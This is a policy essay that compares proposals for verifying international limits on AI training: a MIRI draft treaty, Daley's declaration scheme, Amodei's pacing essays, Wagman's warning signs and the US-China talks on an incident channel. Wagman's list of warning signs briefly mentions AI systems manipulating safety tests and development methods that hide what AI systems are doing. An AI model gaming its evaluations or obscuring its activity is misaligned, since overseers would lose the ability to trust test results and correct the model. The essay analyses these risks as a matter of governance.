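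The draft would also allow protective actions against holdouts. Its legal basis for them is the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how far it permits force against a future threat. Members could presume that a run above the cap was aimed at superintelligence, but they would first need credible evidence that the run had happened. Their promise not to retaliate would not bind the holdout or its friends.

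A willing outsider could provide the missing evidence by accepting inspections. Taiwan is not a member of the NPT, but it accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip industry. Such an arrangement would not help with a state that wanted to keep its training secret.

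A member could also become an outsider by leaving. The draft requires 12 months' notice, compared with three under the NPT, and a departing state would have to hand over its large clusters or disable them. A government leaving to train a forbidden model would be the least likely to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. They also accept that leaders who feared a secret project might consider matching it by scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

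### How much doubt governments should accept

A treaty with inspections still leaves some doubt, and governments have to agree on how much to accept. That was the issue in 1963 when Moscow and Washington argued over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year, although they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The number mattered to both because an inspection could reveal a secret nuclear test but could also give the inspectors an opportunity to spy.

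Suppose instruments recorded 50 unexplained tremors in a country each year, five of which were secret tests, and inspectors chose which ones to visit at random. With three inspections, they would have a 28% chance of visiting at least one test site. With seven, the chance would be 55%. A seismologist could improve these estimates, for example by ruling out some of the tremors, but could not say whether a 28% chance of exposure was enough, because that depends on what a cheat would gain, what the penalty would be and how much the other side fears a hidden test.

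Daley uses Nancy Gallagher's historical work to argue that "adequate" verification is always a political settlement of this kind. A cap on training would raise similar questions about how large a secret run monitors must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon. Some doubts would expose real defects, but opponents could also treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody could verify the agreement.

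Daley also claims that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Suppose a country gives inspectors records of how busy its chips have been, and the records confirm that it has obeyed the cap. A better program for analysing them might also reveal when a company runs its experiments, how often its hardware fails and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis. Because the country cannot know what a future AI system might extract from the stored records, it hands over less. Its rival then has more doubts and asks for more access, which makes the country even more worried about spying.

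This extends Coe and Vaynman's argument about the danger of openness. It is plausible, but no AI agreement exists to test it on. Satellites also reduce doubt without anyone's permission, and a country cannot block them by withholding its records. Daley accepts this but thinks AI could reveal more by combining satellite images with the records.

An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and trying out ways to monitor a nuclear test ban, and negotiators built many of its ideas into the 1996 treaty. Joint technical work can therefore help governments agree, although AI is changing too fast for them to wait 20 years.

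Daley suggests a faster version for AI. Companies, governments and independent scientists would repeatedly test what a monitoring system could detect and what secrets it would leak. A trusted panel would examine ways of cheating and publish how uncertain its conclusions were. This would make it harder for opponents to revive the same objection whenever an agreement seemed close. He also wants monitoring devices that keep the compliance result separate from all other information and let the inspected country check what information leaves the building. He admits that nobody knows whether this could withstand a determined government.

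Under Daley's milder agreement, a country that suspected an undeclared run would first request access. Penalties that both sides had already accepted would follow, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets. Daley thinks this agreement is possible only if neither country expects a small lead to become permanent, because otherwise the leader would have little reason to join. The agreement would also need help from other countries that host large numbers of chips.

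### The pacing debate of 2026

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed slowing AI development without stopping it. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic countries would agree on limits, and the United States and its allies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He called the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and he acknowledged that it would be hard to check whether other governments complied.

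In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wanted the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls, and he welcomed the planned channel for reporting AI incidents. He also proposed legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors.

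Export controls avoid the problem of detection because they do not require anyone to prove a violation. But if China expects the controls to stay whatever it does, they give it no extra reason to slow down. Amodei's company also competes with the Chinese developers that the controls restrict. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks it was reasonable to suspect AI companies of self-interest when they called for a slowdown, but she now finds their concerns much harder to dismiss.

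Her main objection is that evaluators inside a company cannot settle doubts between rival countries. If an American nonprofit reported that an American company had kept its promises, the Chinese government would have to take the nonprofit's word for it. The American government would have the same problem with a Chinese evaluator.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to bring about a deal that binds both countries. China's refusal would be public, so Washington would not need evidence of a secret training run before applying pressure.

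The American ban on nuclear cooperation with India worked in a similar way, and India still had its weapons after 30 years. Such pressure also falls on a country that stays out of an agreement but trains nothing forbidden.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. It is unclear how large the lead would have to be, how long it would have to last and how it would turn into military power. The answers affect how readily a government should match. In the earlier example, matching was justified above a 20% chance of defection because falling behind was four times as harmful as training needlessly. If the two were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%.

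Wagman would have the United States and China agree in advance on warning signs that would make both slow down. Her examples include:

- AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research without human help
- more sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate safety tests
- rapid progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual growth in the use of computing power
- development methods that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing

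Both countries could want such a deal even if they disagreed about surveillance, censorship or military AI, because neither would benefit from losing control of its own systems. Wagman writes that perfect verification is impossible, so governments should aim to make cheating too risky and expensive to be worthwhile.

Most of these signs would appear first inside a company. Outsiders might notice a new data centre, but they would rarely see a model manipulating a test. The burden of proof would also fall on whoever wanted to slow down, because development would continue until somebody showed that the agreed signs had appeared. Under a standing cap, by contrast, a developer would need permission to train a large model. Wagman's plan would interrupt less useful work, but the slowdown would never start if a warning sign were missed.

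### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, but not yet about what to do if one suspects the other of a violation. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported on 21 September that the two governments had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. After the summit later that week, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The two descriptions were nearly identical apart from the name, and both promised another exchange in or by November.

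On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said AI talks between America and China would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later the talks were still due, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the planned incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

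Bessent wants each country to be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents involving its own models. Such a channel depends on voluntary reports, and a government that had ordered a secret training run would be very unlikely to report it. The channel could still be useful if governments also used it to ask questions, so that one with a worrying report about a data centre could ask for an explanation before resuming its own training. A denial would prove little, as Zia's denials to Reagan's envoy showed, but an innocent government could offer records or a visit.

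Some Americans want the dialogue to go further. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss slowing development and to find a way to define urgent safety concerns. The Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures, so that governments could act quickly if they later wanted an agreement. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity for an internationally coordinated slowdown. If Daley is right, joint work on verification is worth starting before either side commits to a limit.

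### The same suspicion under each proposal

Suppose an informant tells American intelligence that a country has secretly trained a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the proposed cap. Satellite photographs show a large data centre at the place the informant described, but no other government has spoken to the informant.

Under MAIM, the United States would decide for itself whether to demand an inspection and what to threaten. It might well do nothing, because a run of that size would be far from the fully automated research that Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter. Under MIRI's draft, if the country was a member, inspectors could look for unregistered chips without confirming the informant's story. The coalition would already be refusing to sell chips to a non-member, but would need better evidence of the run before doing much more.

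Under Daley's agreement, a member would have broken the rules by not declaring the run, but a holdout would not have. Under Wagman's plan, a single run of this size would probably not count as a warning sign, since companies routinely train larger models.

| Proposal | Who has to prove what | Sanctions | Tolerance | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM (Hendrycks and colleagues) | The suspect has to satisfy its rival | Less important than sabotage | Likely below the red line | Allowed below the red line |
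| MIRI's draft, for a member (Scher and colleagues) | The accuser has to find unregistered chips | Possible without proof of a run | Harder to justify once inspectors find the chips | Forbidden unless a state leaves |
| MIRI's draft, for a holdout | The accuser needs credible evidence of a run, except to refuse chip sales | Chip sales stop from the start | Likely if the evidence is weak | Forbidden unless a state leaves |
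| Advance declaration (Daley) | Members have to declare large runs, and an accuser has to justify a request for access | Penalties agreed in advance | Governments negotiate how much doubt to accept | Legal if declared |
| Warning signs (Wagman) | Whoever wants a slowdown has to show the signs | Cheating has to be costly | The normal state until the signs appear | Likely if either side doubts the other |

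MIRI's draft makes sanctions against a member easiest to justify, because a count of chips is simpler to agree on than the size of a past training run. But the United States and China could still veto sanctions against themselves or their friends, so chip counts would help most against less powerful members.

The proposals do less to prevent matching. Sanctions usually need partners and sabotage risks retaliation, but a government that already has the chips can resume training alone and in secret. MIRI's draft agreement would require that government to give up its large clusters and wait a year before leaving. A government that believed its rival was months from superintelligence would be unlikely to do either.
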